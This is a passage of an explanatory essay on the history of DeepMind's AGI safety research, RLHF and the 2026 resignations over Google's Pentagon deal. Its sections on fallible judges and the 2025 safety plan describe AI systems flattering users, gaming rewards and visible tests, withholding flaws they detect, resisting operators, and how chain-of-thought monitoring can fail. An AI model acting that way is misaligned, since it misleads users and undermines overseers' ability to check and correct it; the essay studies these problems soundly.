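Christiano thought that training on written examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. He believed ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The evidence on this is mixed. Christiano saw a modest improvement between an OpenAI model trained on examples that raters liked and a later one trained with full RLHF. Another commenter found ChatGPT much better at conversation than the earlier model, but OpenAI may have changed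 other things between them, such as the training data.

Both sides eventually agreed that $10 billion was a small part of the total, which the critic put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. One respondent estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The critic thought the harm was greater because more of the new money would go directly towards AGI. Neither could measure the effect on competition between companies, which may matter more than the money.

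Christiano's stronger argument is that researchers needed RLHF to study alignment at all. Recursive reward modelling and similar methods learn from expensive human judgements, so nobody could test them until basic RLHF worked. Researchers also couldn't find out how such training fails without a system to examine. Before 2017, many of them had assumed that human feedback would cost too much, and some had spent years on problems that cheap feedback largely removes.

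This is a convincing case for doing the research at some point, but a less convincing one for doing it early. Christiano thought somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. When a critic replied that his work must then have made no difference, he answered that doing things sooner matters. But developing RLHF sooner brings forward the harm as much as the benefits.

DeepMind's group also intended its work to be commercially useful. The 2018 paper says that aligned agents should cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody has a reason to build unaligned ones. A safety method protects no one if companies refuse to use it, and the group could hardly have developed one that companies were eager to use without also helping them sell AI. The 2017 paper probably sped up commercial AI a little, but OpenAI did most of the work that took the method from simulated robots to a popular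 product.

### Judges who can be fooled

By 2023 Leike himself was saying that RLHF would not be enough for systems much more capable than people. RLHF trains a model to avoid mistakes that people notice. The model may learn to avoid mistakes in general, or only the ones that people would catch, and its behaviour during training looks the same either way. In the second case, it could write code with a security hole that no reviewer finds.

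The probability formula also shows how flattery, a more ordinary example, can arise. Suppose two replies are equally accurate, but one praises the user, and raters choose that one 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices by giving the flattering reply an extra 0.41 points, since exp(0.41) / (exp(0.41) + 1) is about 0.6. Reinforcement learning then maximises the reward, so unless something else in the training prevents it, the model will flatter users almost every time, even though the raters only mildly preferred flattery.

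Something similar happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and with the users who tried it before release. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

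Leike's answer to fallible judges was a simple form of recursive reward modelling. In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he described training a model to criticise another model's work, because confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. He also proposed a way to check whether the critic reports all the flaws it can detect. Researchers plant subtle flaws in good answers, train one copy of the model to tell flawed answers from sound ones, and ask another copy to write criticisms. If the first copy detects 80 of 100 flaws and the second mentions only 50, the model can detect at least 30 flaws that it doesn't report.

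Filan objected that the critic might learn to write criticisms that merely sound good, and that people relying on it would become better at spotting apparent problems than real ones. Leike called this a valid concern and said researchers would have to measure it. His team had also found that people who couldn't code didn't know what to ask an assistant when looking for bugs, so an assistant is of limited use to a judge who knows nothing about the subject.

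Developers now also use rewards that need no human judge, such as whether a program passes its tests. This removes the incentive to flatter, but in the cheating experiments of 2026, agents also exploited visible tests. Efroni's planted loopholes partly address this problem, but they work only because the experimenter knows where the loopholes are, and a judge of an unfamiliar chip design doesn't.

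## How much of the agenda came from these ties, and what did it leave out?

In June 2016, before Krakovna and Leike had joined DeepMind, six researchers elsewhere published a list of safety problems that closely resembles the group's later programme. Three of the researchers worked at Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, and the rest at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. People outside DeepMind were already thinking about these problems, so the group might have studied them even if it had hired other people.

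*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, suggests that the agenda's ideas were circulating in machine learning generally. But the recruits may have brought the ideas with them, or Legg may already have had them and hired people who agreed. The ideas may also have grown out of Marcus Hutter's theory of ideal agents. These explanations overlap, since Legg was Hutter's student and did much of the hiring, but each implies a different place where the ideas should have appeared first.

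### Where the ideas first appeared

*AI Safety Gridworlds* credits earlier work for nearly every problem it covers, and the references in the 2016 list fill some of the gaps. For each research line, the table gives an early statement, possibly not the earliest, and rates how much the line owes to existential-risk circles.

| Research line | Early statement | Where the author worked | Who carried it into DeepMind | Link to the circles |
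| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switches | Armstrong on utility indifference, 2010 | FHI | Orseau, writing with Armstrong | Strong |
| Behaving well when unwatched | Bostrom on the "treacherous turn", 2014 | FHI | Leike, Krakovna and co-authors | Strong |
| Side effects | Armstrong on "reduced impact", 2012 | FHI | Krakovna and Orseau | Fairly strong |
| Loopholes in the objective | Bostrom on "perverse instantiation", 2014 | FHI | Krakovna and co-authors | Moderate |
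| Faking the reward | Ring and Orseau, 2011 | A university in Paris (Orseau) | Orseau | Weak |
| Learning from human judgements | Two research papers, 2012 | Mainstream machine learning | Leike, Martic and Legg, with OpenAI | Weak for the idea, moderate for the 2017 version |
| Friendly and hostile surroundings | Research on games of chance against an opponent, 2002 | Mainstream machine learning | Ortega | None known |
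| Unfamiliar surroundings; safe exploration | Surveys from 2009 and 2014 | Mainstream machine learning | Nobody in particular | None known |

The agenda's strongest links to existential-risk circles are all in specification problems, where the reward function itself is at fault. Robustness problems mostly came from ordinary machine learning. Amodei and colleagues saw the same division in 2016, when they found plenty of earlier work on exploring safely and coping with unfamiliar data, but much less on side effects and reward hacking.

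They also suggested why these problems had been neglected. Researchers with simple agents had little cause to worry, because an agent has to be fairly sophisticated to cheat dangerously, and side effects are more likely in complicated surroundings. If that is right, mainstream researchers would probably have reached these problems once their agents improved, and the existential-risk circles would have brought the work forward by some years. That could still matter a great deal if AGI arrives soon.

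Even the strong links are less exclusive than the table suggests. Before *Superintelligence* appeared, Stephen Omohundro had argued that almost any system with a goal would try to preserve itself. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed formalising Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not harm people. Their paper dealt mainly with planning programs, but it anticipated part of the work on side effects by almost two decades.

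### What each explanation accounts for

If the recruits brought the agenda, their work at DeepMind should resemble their earlier work. Orseau's does, because he had already spent years studying agents that tamper with their rewards or their own code. Krakovna moved from interpretability, the eventual subject of her thesis, to the work on side effects and specification gaming for which she became known. Leike arrived with theorems about AIXI and within a year was training agents on human choices.

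The two people with the clearest institutional ties changed their research the most. Their ties better explain why they wanted to work on safety than what they worked on. The main exception is the off-switch research, but Armstrong, who brought the idea, stayed in Oxford.

Legg's influence best explains why the group existed. He had wanted background safety work inside an AGI project since 2009, and by early 2017 he was leading it. But his early statements described a general worry and a way to organise the research, not specific problems like those in the table. He also co-wrote papers on gridworlds, human preferences and hostile surroundings, which suggests he backed his staff's ideas more than he prescribed his own. Crediting Legg doesn't remove the influence of existential-risk circles either, because he had won a prize named after the Singularity Institute before he founded DeepMind.

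Much of the agenda's mathematics came from Hutter's theory, which gave Orseau, Leike and Everitt a shared model of an agent that maximises reward. The reward-faking problem follows naturally from that model. Researchers in Canberra also studied safety in its own right. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, which Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote at the Australian National University in 2018, surveyed the known problems and the solutions proposed for them.

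Hutter's theory explains less about which questions the group chose. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues worried that agents might avoid correction, manipulate users or interfere with their own training. Bostrom and Armstrong had similar worries, and Carey had worked at FHI. Research on human feedback drew little on Hutter, and Leike took it up as he was moving away from that kind of theory.

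The argument that the agenda was already circulating in the field rests on its overlap with Amodei's list of five problems. The gridworlds cover four of them: side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and unfamiliar surroundings. The fifth was how to supervise an agent when checking its work requires a lot of resources. Leike and his co-authors left it out because it was hard to build as a gridworld, but it became the centre of their reward modelling programme.

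The gridworlds also cover four problems outside the five. Two of them, interruption and the absent supervisor, came from FHI. Self-modification came from the work of Orseau, Everitt and others on ideal agents, and hostile surroundings from mainstream machine learning. By this rough count, the ties to FHI added two of the eight problems.

That count would be more convincing if the list were independent of the same circles. Amodei and colleagues credited Armstrong's 2012 post with an informal version of the side-effects problem, and described reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", which MIRI had studied. Paul Christiano, one of the six authors, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The six thanked Legg, Orseau, Krakovna and David Krueger for detailed feedback, and Toby Ord of FHI and Jessica Taylor of MIRI for discussions.

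"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" tried to separate the problems from the argument about extinction. It argued that accidents could be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. It described FHI's and MIRI's work as part of a "futurist community", and MIRI's as more philosophical than its own. The paper's list therefore made the problems respectable to people with no interest in superintelligence, but it is poor evidence that the problems would have surfaced without people who were interested in it.

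Burden credits both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning with attracting talent and money to the field after 2014. The two came at nearly the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Deep learning also gave researchers agents to experiment on.

### Would somebody else have written the papers?

Donors in effective altruism had a practical reason to ask whether safety research would have happened anyway, since a grant achieves little if it would have. From 2016 a donor published yearly reviews of the field on the Effective Altruism Forum, and in the first asked whether researchers who didn't care about safety would have written each paper. *2018 ai safety literature review and charity*, which covers papers from 2017 despite its title, calls MIRI's mathematical work on agents "unreplaceable" because hardly anyone without MIRI's worries would do it.

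The donor made no such judgement about DeepMind's group. The paper on human preferences was possibly the donor's favourite of the year, but the donor traced its approach to ideas that Christiano had been discussing for some time. The following year, the donor thought the DeepMind team's decision to concentrate on reward modelling was more newsworthy than the ideas themselves.

About 95 papers in 2017 took up problems from Amodei's list, but the reviewer wasn't sure how much of this work the list had inspired. The count is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. One paper's method let a learning agent explore only as long as it didn't stray too far from an expert's behaviour. The paper largely extended earlier research on self-driving cars, so the researchers might have written it without having heard of AI safety.

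Other researchers were probably less likely to have taken up the specification problems on their own. The review also describes a survey of hundreds of AI researchers. Most found the argument for catastrophic risk somewhat plausible but doubted that anyone could do much about it in the short term, and researchers seldom spend years on a problem they consider premature. A year after the gridworlds came out, the reviewer found only one citing paper that had used them, though Alexander Turner had also used them in a post on side effects.

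These reviews are the opinion of one person, who was not neutral. The reviewer had been a summer fellow at MIRI, had once applied for a job at FHI, and had friends at both. The reviewer also had to guess who else would have done the work.

### Ortega as a comparison

Ortega's case is a small test of these ties' influence, because he joined at about the same time as Krakovna and Leike but had no known job or grant from an existential-risk institute. He may still have had some connection, since the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, has a biography of him, *Dr. Pedro A. Ortega*, from his years in Tübingen. It describes his research on learning and decision-making and contains no view about extinction.

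In an old profile from his Max Planck institute (*Pedro Ortega*), Ortega listed his interests as the links between information theory, control, economics and causality. His safety research continued in that direction. In *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018), Ortega and Legg asked how an agent could tell whether its surroundings were helping or opposing it. They defined friendliness and hostility by how the surroundings react to the agent's private strategy.

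Suppose someone who knows the agent's habits hides a reward in one of two boxes, and the agent opens the left box 80% of the time. The agent will find the reward 80% of the time if a friend hides it on the left, but only 20% of the time if an enemy hides it on the right. With a friend, the agent should always open the same box. Against an enemy, its best option is to toss a coin, which finds the reward half the time.

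This is useful safety research, and none of it requires believing that AI might cause extinction. The same is true of *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), which also reflects the interest in causality. The paper admits that the team had too often misread what an agent was doing, and sets out to study agents with the rigour of a medical trial. For example, a robot that turns left at a red sign may be reading the sign, or it may have learned that the exit is always on the left. Changing only the sign's colour would show which explanation is right.

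Ortega also co-wrote the gridworlds paper, so he worked on the shared agenda after joining DeepMind. His own projects leaned towards robustness and understanding agents, while the work on off switches and side effects came mainly from people with ties to Oxford or to Hutter. One case can't establish a pattern, but his is consistent with the table. DeepMind could have built a safety group without recruiting from existential-risk circles, but that group would probably have spent less time on whether an agent would let people stop it.

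### The charge of narrowness

None of the eight gridworld problems is about racial bias, surveillance or people losing their jobs. The researchers left these topics out deliberately, since they chose problems with very powerful future agents in mind and called them complementary to the short-term problems of existing systems. Amodei and colleagues had likewise listed fairness, privacy, misuse and economic effects as related problems outside their subject.

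Critics think such choices reflect who makes them. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) collect academic criticisms of the alignment community, including some they consider stereotyped. Some critics claim that all of the community's concerns are rooted in eugenics. A more measured criticism is that its members are mostly highly educated, fairly affluent white men from elite universities who treat their own priorities as humanity's. Such people are unlikely to lose a job or a loan because of a biased algorithm, so extinction is one of the few AI risks that threaten them personally.

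Critics also say the extinction argument draws talented students, money and official attention away from people whom AI is already harming, and even helps the companies responsible recruit staff. That criticism would apply to Leike's appeals for applicants on an effective altruist podcast.

The most developed civil-society version of this criticism comes from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future should dominate our priorities. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and a trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived. On average the project would save a million lives, so it would take priority over one that is certain to save 10,000 people today.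 With numbers that large, preventing extinction would take priority over addressing almost any present injustice.

Loi and his co-authors object that the probabilities in such sums are opinions collected from experts rather than measured frequencies, and that duties such as respecting human rights don't fit into the sum at all. In their best argument, they accept the longtermists' aim and argue that violations of rights could weaken democracy, that a weakened democracy could fail to cooperate with others, and that humanity could then be unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but it gets much less attention, perhaps because its many steps make it harder to model.

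They add that distant risks suit AI companies, because losing control of AI would threaten profits only in a situation where profits no longer mattered. In their view, research on extinction also lets a company look responsible without answering for what its products do now.

Some of this criticism does not apply to DeepMind's group. A 5% chance of everyone dying within a few decades is worth taking seriously even without counting a trillion future people, and Legg's lowest guess in 2011 was about that high. It is also unclear that the group diverted money from anyone working on bias. Google paid its salaries, and would most likely have spent the money on more research into making AI capable. The recruits came from several countries, and Ortega had earned his first degree in Chile, but nearly all of them had backgrounds in computing, mathematics or statistics.

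That narrow range of training matters more than the philosophy. The group's example of a side effect was a broken vase, and when the group turned to human judgements, it set aside the question of whose should count. Sociologists or lawyers might have started with that question. But a different pool of applicants would not necessarily have changed the agenda, because DeepMind had created the jobs to study AGI safety.

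### A separate unit for ethics

DeepMind gave many of the other questions to a separate unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, set up in 2017. *Safety and Ethics*, an undated page on DeepMind's website, describes a team of ethicists and policy researchers who study AI's effects on society and work with the company's AI researchers. The team supported public discussions and citizens' juries with the Royal Society and the RSA, a British charity, and gave universities unrestricted grants. The page also mentions scholarships for students from underrepresented backgrounds, which might eventually widen the pool of recruits.

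This counters the criticism that DeepMind cared only about distant catastrophe. The split also makes practical sense, because being able to prove that interruptions don't affect what Q-learning learns doesn't give a researcher special insight into unemployment.

But the arrangement confirms another part of the criticism. Bristow and colleagues report the objection that if "safety" means only preventing extinction, a biased system in law enforcement isn't a safety problem, even for the people it harms. At DeepMind, the safety teams worked on how to build the systems, while the ethics unit studied consequences and organised discussions. Fixing a model that treats some groups unfairly requires changing the model, which a citizens' jury can't do. DeepMind's description of the two teams leaves out what either cost and whether the ethicists could delay a product, so it is impossible to tell whether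 the unit had real influence or mainly improved the company's image.

### Do the methods help with present harms?

The group's defenders can reply that its methods have always applied to current systems as well as future ones. DeepMind describes its safety work as serving AI systems "both now and in the future", and training on human judgements has shaped chatbots that many people use. The team that Geoffrey Irving led at DeepMind covered both AGI safety and the safety of language models, according to his profile on the website of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. Researchers have also revisited the 2017 problems using current systems, as in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026).

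Bristow and colleagues find more common ground than the public quarrel suggests. Both sides want outside regulation, think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously enough, and fear that mistakes in today's systems will be hard to undo later. A method for finding out what a model has really learned could help either side.

The reply works best for harms that nobody intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three problems from Amodei's list to real cases, so the categories describe things that happen. But the paper also examines each case for aspects that the existing frameworks handle badly.

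Reward modelling can be applied to hiring and still fail, because a model that accurately learns recruiters' preferences also learns their biases. Suppose recruiters compare pairs of equally qualified applicants, a man and a woman, and pick the man 60% of the time. A system trained on these choices could pick the man every time, just as raters' slight preference for praise can lead a chatbot to flatter constantly.

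Surveillance is an even harder case for the agenda's defenders. Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case in which a system produces a harmful result that its designer did not intend. A camera network that recognises protesters and reports them to the police may do exactly what its designer wanted. It could pass every test of specification and robustness, and better safety research would only make it more reliable. The same is true of software that a company buys to replace its staff. The people harmed in these cases object to who gets to give the system its instructions, not to how well it follows them.

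## What became of the group, and was joining DeepMind the right choice?

Victoria Krakovna and Tom Everitt were still at DeepMind in April 2025, when they and 28 co-authors published "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", the company's plan for its safety research. Their co-authors included Shane Legg, as well as Rohin Shah, Zachary Kenton, Sebastian Farquhar and Vladimir Mikulik from the later wave of recruits. Alex Turner, who had generalised Krakovna's penalty for side effects in 2019, before he worked at DeepMind, was also a co-author. In July 2026 Turner published a long account of why he had resigned. It raised the question of whether people who fear AI should work for a company that is building it, a question every recruit with Krakovna's worries had faced on joining.

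### Who stayed and who left

Legg, now the company's Chief AGI Scientist, was still there when Turner wrote. Jan Leike had left for OpenAI in early 2021. In 2023 he became co-leader of a new team there that was meant to work out how to align superintelligent systems, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. He resigned in May 2024, saying publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that he thought safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month.

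Richard Ngo, who had left DeepMind for a doctorate in philosophy, joined OpenAI in 2021. He left in late 2024, saying that events at the company had made it harder for him to trust that his work there would do good in the long run. Elizabeth Barnes also went to OpenAI and then founded the testing organisation METR. Geoffrey Irving, who had led one of DeepMind's alignment teams, became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute.

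So leaving DeepMind usually didn't mean giving up on frontier companies, the ones that build the most advanced models. Leike has now worked at three of them. He complained that the second neglected safety, and he evidently thought another company might do better. Barnes and Irving decided to test the companies' models from outside.

### The team in 2025

By early 2025, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team did most of DeepMind's technical work on severe harms from AI. It had grown out of the two teams that advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. One half of the team worked on alignment, while the other developed and applied the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on what to do when a model becomes capable of severe harm.

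DeepMind didn't say how many people were on the team when it advertised for new members that year, but around ten of them were also supervising outside researchers, so the team must have been several times the size of the original group. Those outside researchers, about 50 over the previous year, had produced some 25 papers.

It had four leaders, and Legg was its executive sponsor. Anca Dragan is a Berkeley professor who studied how robots can work out what people want, and Dave Orr came from elsewhere in Google. Shah had ties to effective altruism, and Allan Dafoe had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. University machine learning was therefore better represented among the leaders than before, but people from existential-risk circles still held two of the four positions.

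The distinction is also less clear than it was, because a career in a respectable university department no longer suggests that a researcher is far removed from worries about existential risk. Shah took his doctorate at Berkeley, where Dragan was one of his supervisors. Barnes had interned at Stuart Russell's centre there, where Turner also spent several summers and did a postdoc. Berkeley seems to have taken over part of the role Oxford played around 2016, though Russell had long been one of the few prominent computer scientists to take existential risk seriously.

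The bigger change came above the team in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations without the title of chief executive. According to Fortune (2026), he works in California and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. Hassabis said he wanted time for the big picture, and the next month the company launched the DeepMind Institute to debate what AGI will bring, including its safety, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). But none of the three founders who had thought about superintelligence since 2010 now runs the company day to day.

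### What survived of the early agenda

The 2025 plan is about language models and the agents built on them, and it aims at methods that developers could use soon. A rough comparison with the work of 2016 to 2019 looks like this:

| Early research | Place in the 2025 plan |
| --- | --- |
| Specification gaming | One of two main causes of misalignment |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | Part of the second cause, in which a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward |
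| Recursive reward modelling | Part of "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people to judge AI |
| Understanding what agents have learned | A supporting tool |
| Side-effect penalties, safe interruptibility, the theory of AIXI | No main line of work |
| Misuse by people, protection against theft, monitoring | Largely new |

Debate is one form of amplified oversight. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes to a human judge. Like Leike's critic models, debate relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. Its weakness is that the more persuasive debater may be wrong.

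In 2025, Farquhar and his colleagues proposed a new remedy, called MONA, for old problems like that of the cleaning robot that empties its own bin so that it can clean up the same dirt again. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the points for cleaning the carpet a second time also count in favour of the earlier decision to dump the dirt. MONA instead rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how sensible it looks to an overseer. Dumping dirt on a carpet earns no immediate reward and looks foolish, so the robot never learns to do it, even if nobody has foreseen the trick. The drawback is that the robot also can't learn a clever long-term plan that its overseer doesn't see the value of.

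The largest departure is that the 2025 plan prepares for alignment to fail. Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent with no reason to resist its operator. The plan has the same goal, but adds a second line of defence that should work even against a model that does resist, by restricting what it can reach and watching what it does. Language models make monitoring easier because they often write out their reasoning before they act. If a model writes that it will disable a log so that nobody notices a deleted file, a second program can read this and raise an alarm. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, isn't always an accurate record of how the model reached its decision, and later models may reason in ways that nobody can read.

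The paper divides the risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, the last of which arise when many people and systems interact and nobody is clearly at fault. It concentrates on the first two, which widens the old agenda, since that had left misuse out. But it defines misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intentions. If a government uses a model for surveillance under a contract the developer has signed, that isn't misalignment, and it isn't clearly misuse by this definition. Critics had found a similar gap in the early agenda, and Turner resigned over something that neither category clearly covered.

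### What a safety researcher gains from being inside

When Shah was recruiting in early 2025, he argued for joining because he thought DeepMind was one of the most likely places for AGI to appear, and somebody had to put safety measures into practice there. His team could work with the best models and large amounts of computing power, which few outsiders could, but it was mainly short of people. He guessed that, for modest growth, a given percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing power.

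He also thought a small team could have a large effect through Google's policies. The Frontier Safety Framework applies across the company, and what Google does tends to influence governments and other developers. According to Shah, the February 2025 version was the first such policy at any company to address models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. He argued that many people across Google had to agree before the company could publish it, and that they would have ignored his team if the company didn't take AGI safety seriously.

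This is good evidence that the company listened to the team, but weaker evidence that the team had power, because the framework is a voluntary policy that Google can rewrite. In the same month, Google removed from its AI principles the promises not to build weapons, or surveillance that breaks international norms, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

The early recruits' own results are a better argument for joining. Leike and his colleagues trained agents on thousands of human choices, which they could hardly have done from a philosophy institute in Oxford, and that method became the basis for much of the later work. Outsiders needed less help from a company once they could download good models, but that was not yet possible in 2016. Shah later concluded that his team should favour work that needs a company's models or will end up in its products, since others can do much of the rest.

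### What the company gains from a safety team

A safety team can make a dangerous project look responsible to regulators and to the company's other researchers, who may work with a clearer conscience because colleagues are handling the risk. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, says he reasoned in a similar way for years, telling himself that if the catastrophic risks were real, other people would find the fixes in time.

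This effect could cancel the good a team does. Suppose a company's AGI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if the company goes ahead with it, and a safety team can cut this to 9%. If the company would go ahead 80% of the time without the team, the overall risk is 8%. If the team makes everyone comfortable enough that the company goes ahead 90% of the time, the overall risk rises to 8.1%.

The answer depends on whether DeepMind would ever have held back from building AGI. It was trying to build AGI years before the first safety recruits arrived, so they can't have swayed its decision to start. They may still have made it easier for DeepMind to hire capability researchers, but nobody has measured this. A more serious charge is that their work on human feedback helped speed up the AI race, and it applies to that research wherever people did it.

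Shah rejected the suggestion that frontier companies pay for safety research as a kind of advertising. He wrote that DeepMind's founders were interested in safety in 2010, when being associated with it hurt a person's prospects. Legg's 2009 lecture supports his account. But Shah's argument is about the founders' sincerity, and by 2026 Pichai was making the decisions that mattered most to Turner.

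### Turner's campaign

*'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Turner had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years. His own account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), begins in January 2026, after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security had shot two people dead. He learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department and tried to get the company to stop. He emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business, and none of them replied.

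In February the campaign's focus shifted to weapons. The Pentagon was demanding that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for compromised foreign firms. Turner expected Google to give in, but senior managers told him it wouldn't.

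Unusually for a staff protest, he concentrated on one person, Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. He thought Google could tolerate losing 100 research engineers but not a few stars. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind as an organisation. The pledge came from the Future of Life Institute, which Krakovna had helped to found, so the protest also tested whether the signatories would keep a promise made to the existential-risk circles.

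About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop such a deal. In March he signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic, the only Google executive to take a public stand. Turner also used his holidays to write 25 pages of contract terms that Google could offer instead. They had two main rules:

- A human must have appropriate control over each use of force.
- Nobody may use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who are not already under investigation.

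A board of seven senior staff would advise on contracts. It couldn't block them, but a yearly report to everyone working on AI would list any cases where managers overrode its advice.

When the two men had lunch, Turner proposed that Dean head the board, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner then sent the document to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. Turner says they never did, though he reminded them more than once and offered to fly to London.

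The Pentagon deal, which the press reported on 27 April, allowed the use of Google's AI for any lawful government purpose and required Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Under its terms, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful decisions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that the deal lacked even the guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founding director of Cambridge's existential-risk centre, called the deal "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Turner found he couldn't do any more work, and left without another job.

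### Google's answer

Google doesn't seem to have replied to Turner directly, but it had defended the deal in April, before his essay. A spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (The Star, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026). Google called access to its commercial models on standard terms a responsible way to support national security. It gave logistics, translation, cybersecurity and vehicle maintenance as examples (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*).

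Those are reasonable uses, and most people would want a democratic government to have good software for them. But the statement doesn't answer the objection that Google has no way to know about the other uses or to stop them.

Hassabis gave a more personal defence in an interview that Turner quotes. He said that the world had become much more dangerous, that companies needed to work with governments, and that Google's principles had always been to weigh benefits against harms and had not changed. Turner replied, correctly, that Hassabis had himself helped to remove the specific prohibitions. A rule that only requires weighing benefits against harms can permit almost anything under enough pressure, which is why people make specific promises in advance. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from July 2026, points out that Hassabis sold DeepMind in 2014 on condition that something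 like this would not happen.

Hassabis had also come to distrust formal safeguards. After Google refused to let DeepMind become partly independent, he told his biographer that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that it was better to earn Google's trust and take part in its decisions. Turner asked what that influence had achieved, and argued that if it were worth much, the contract would contain at least one binding limit.

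His inference has a gap, because outsiders can't see what people inside the company prevented. In February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but internal records showed that the decision followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Turner himself acknowledges this case. He also doesn't quote private conversations without permission, and he tells readers to give less weight to what they can't check. Dean may have argued against the deal privately. He left Google in August to start a company, though he gave reasons other than the deal.

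### What the case shows about influence

Turner had lunch with the chief scientist and got an answer from the chief executive, which is the kind of hearing insiders are supposed to get, but it didn't change the contract. This was a very hard test of an insider's influence, because the decision was Pichai's and the government was then threatening to ruin a competitor. A safety researcher might fail to change such a contract and still have plenty of influence over how engineers train and test Gemini.

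But the contract also affects the safety team's own work. Google must help to change the filters when the government asks. Turner also expects the model to run on military servers with no connection to Google, where nobody trained for the job would read its chain of thought. He is guessing about the set-up, but a commander seems unlikely to send secret plans to an ordinary data centre. If he is right, Google has sold its model for use where one of the main defences in its own safety plan may be missing. He hopes the military will develop the skills to do the monitoring itself.

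In 2018 employee protests led Google to give up Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2026 more than 600 employees signed a letter against the new deal before it became public, and about 1,000 had signed by early May, but the letter had no effect. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organise.

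Two more people resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military use or for developing superintelligence safely, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Sofia Liguori, an engineer, joined in 2023 and first worked on electricity grids. Biddle (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she left over what the company was already doing, not over a future catastrophe. She told the BBC that her contract bars her from criticising Google for life. Google responded that it has channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. If such clauses are common, the public will hear little from the people best placed to judge whether working from inside succeeds.

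### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October 2026, Bengio asked these people to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He argues that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He names Hassabis among the leaders who have often spoken about the risk but done too little about it. He rejects two excuses for racing: that China must not get there first, and that each company is the only one that would behave morally.

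He also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic and then quit the industry in September, accusing both companies of "playing with our lives" (BNN Bloomberg, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Coxon described colleagues who accepted that the race would happen and tried to do their own part as safely as they could, even if they thought it might all spiral out of control.

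Bengio offers them an alternative in LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. His role there gives him an interest in the outcome, though he is open about it. He also says he isn't judging those who stay, and concedes that insiders have far more information and resources to do good with.

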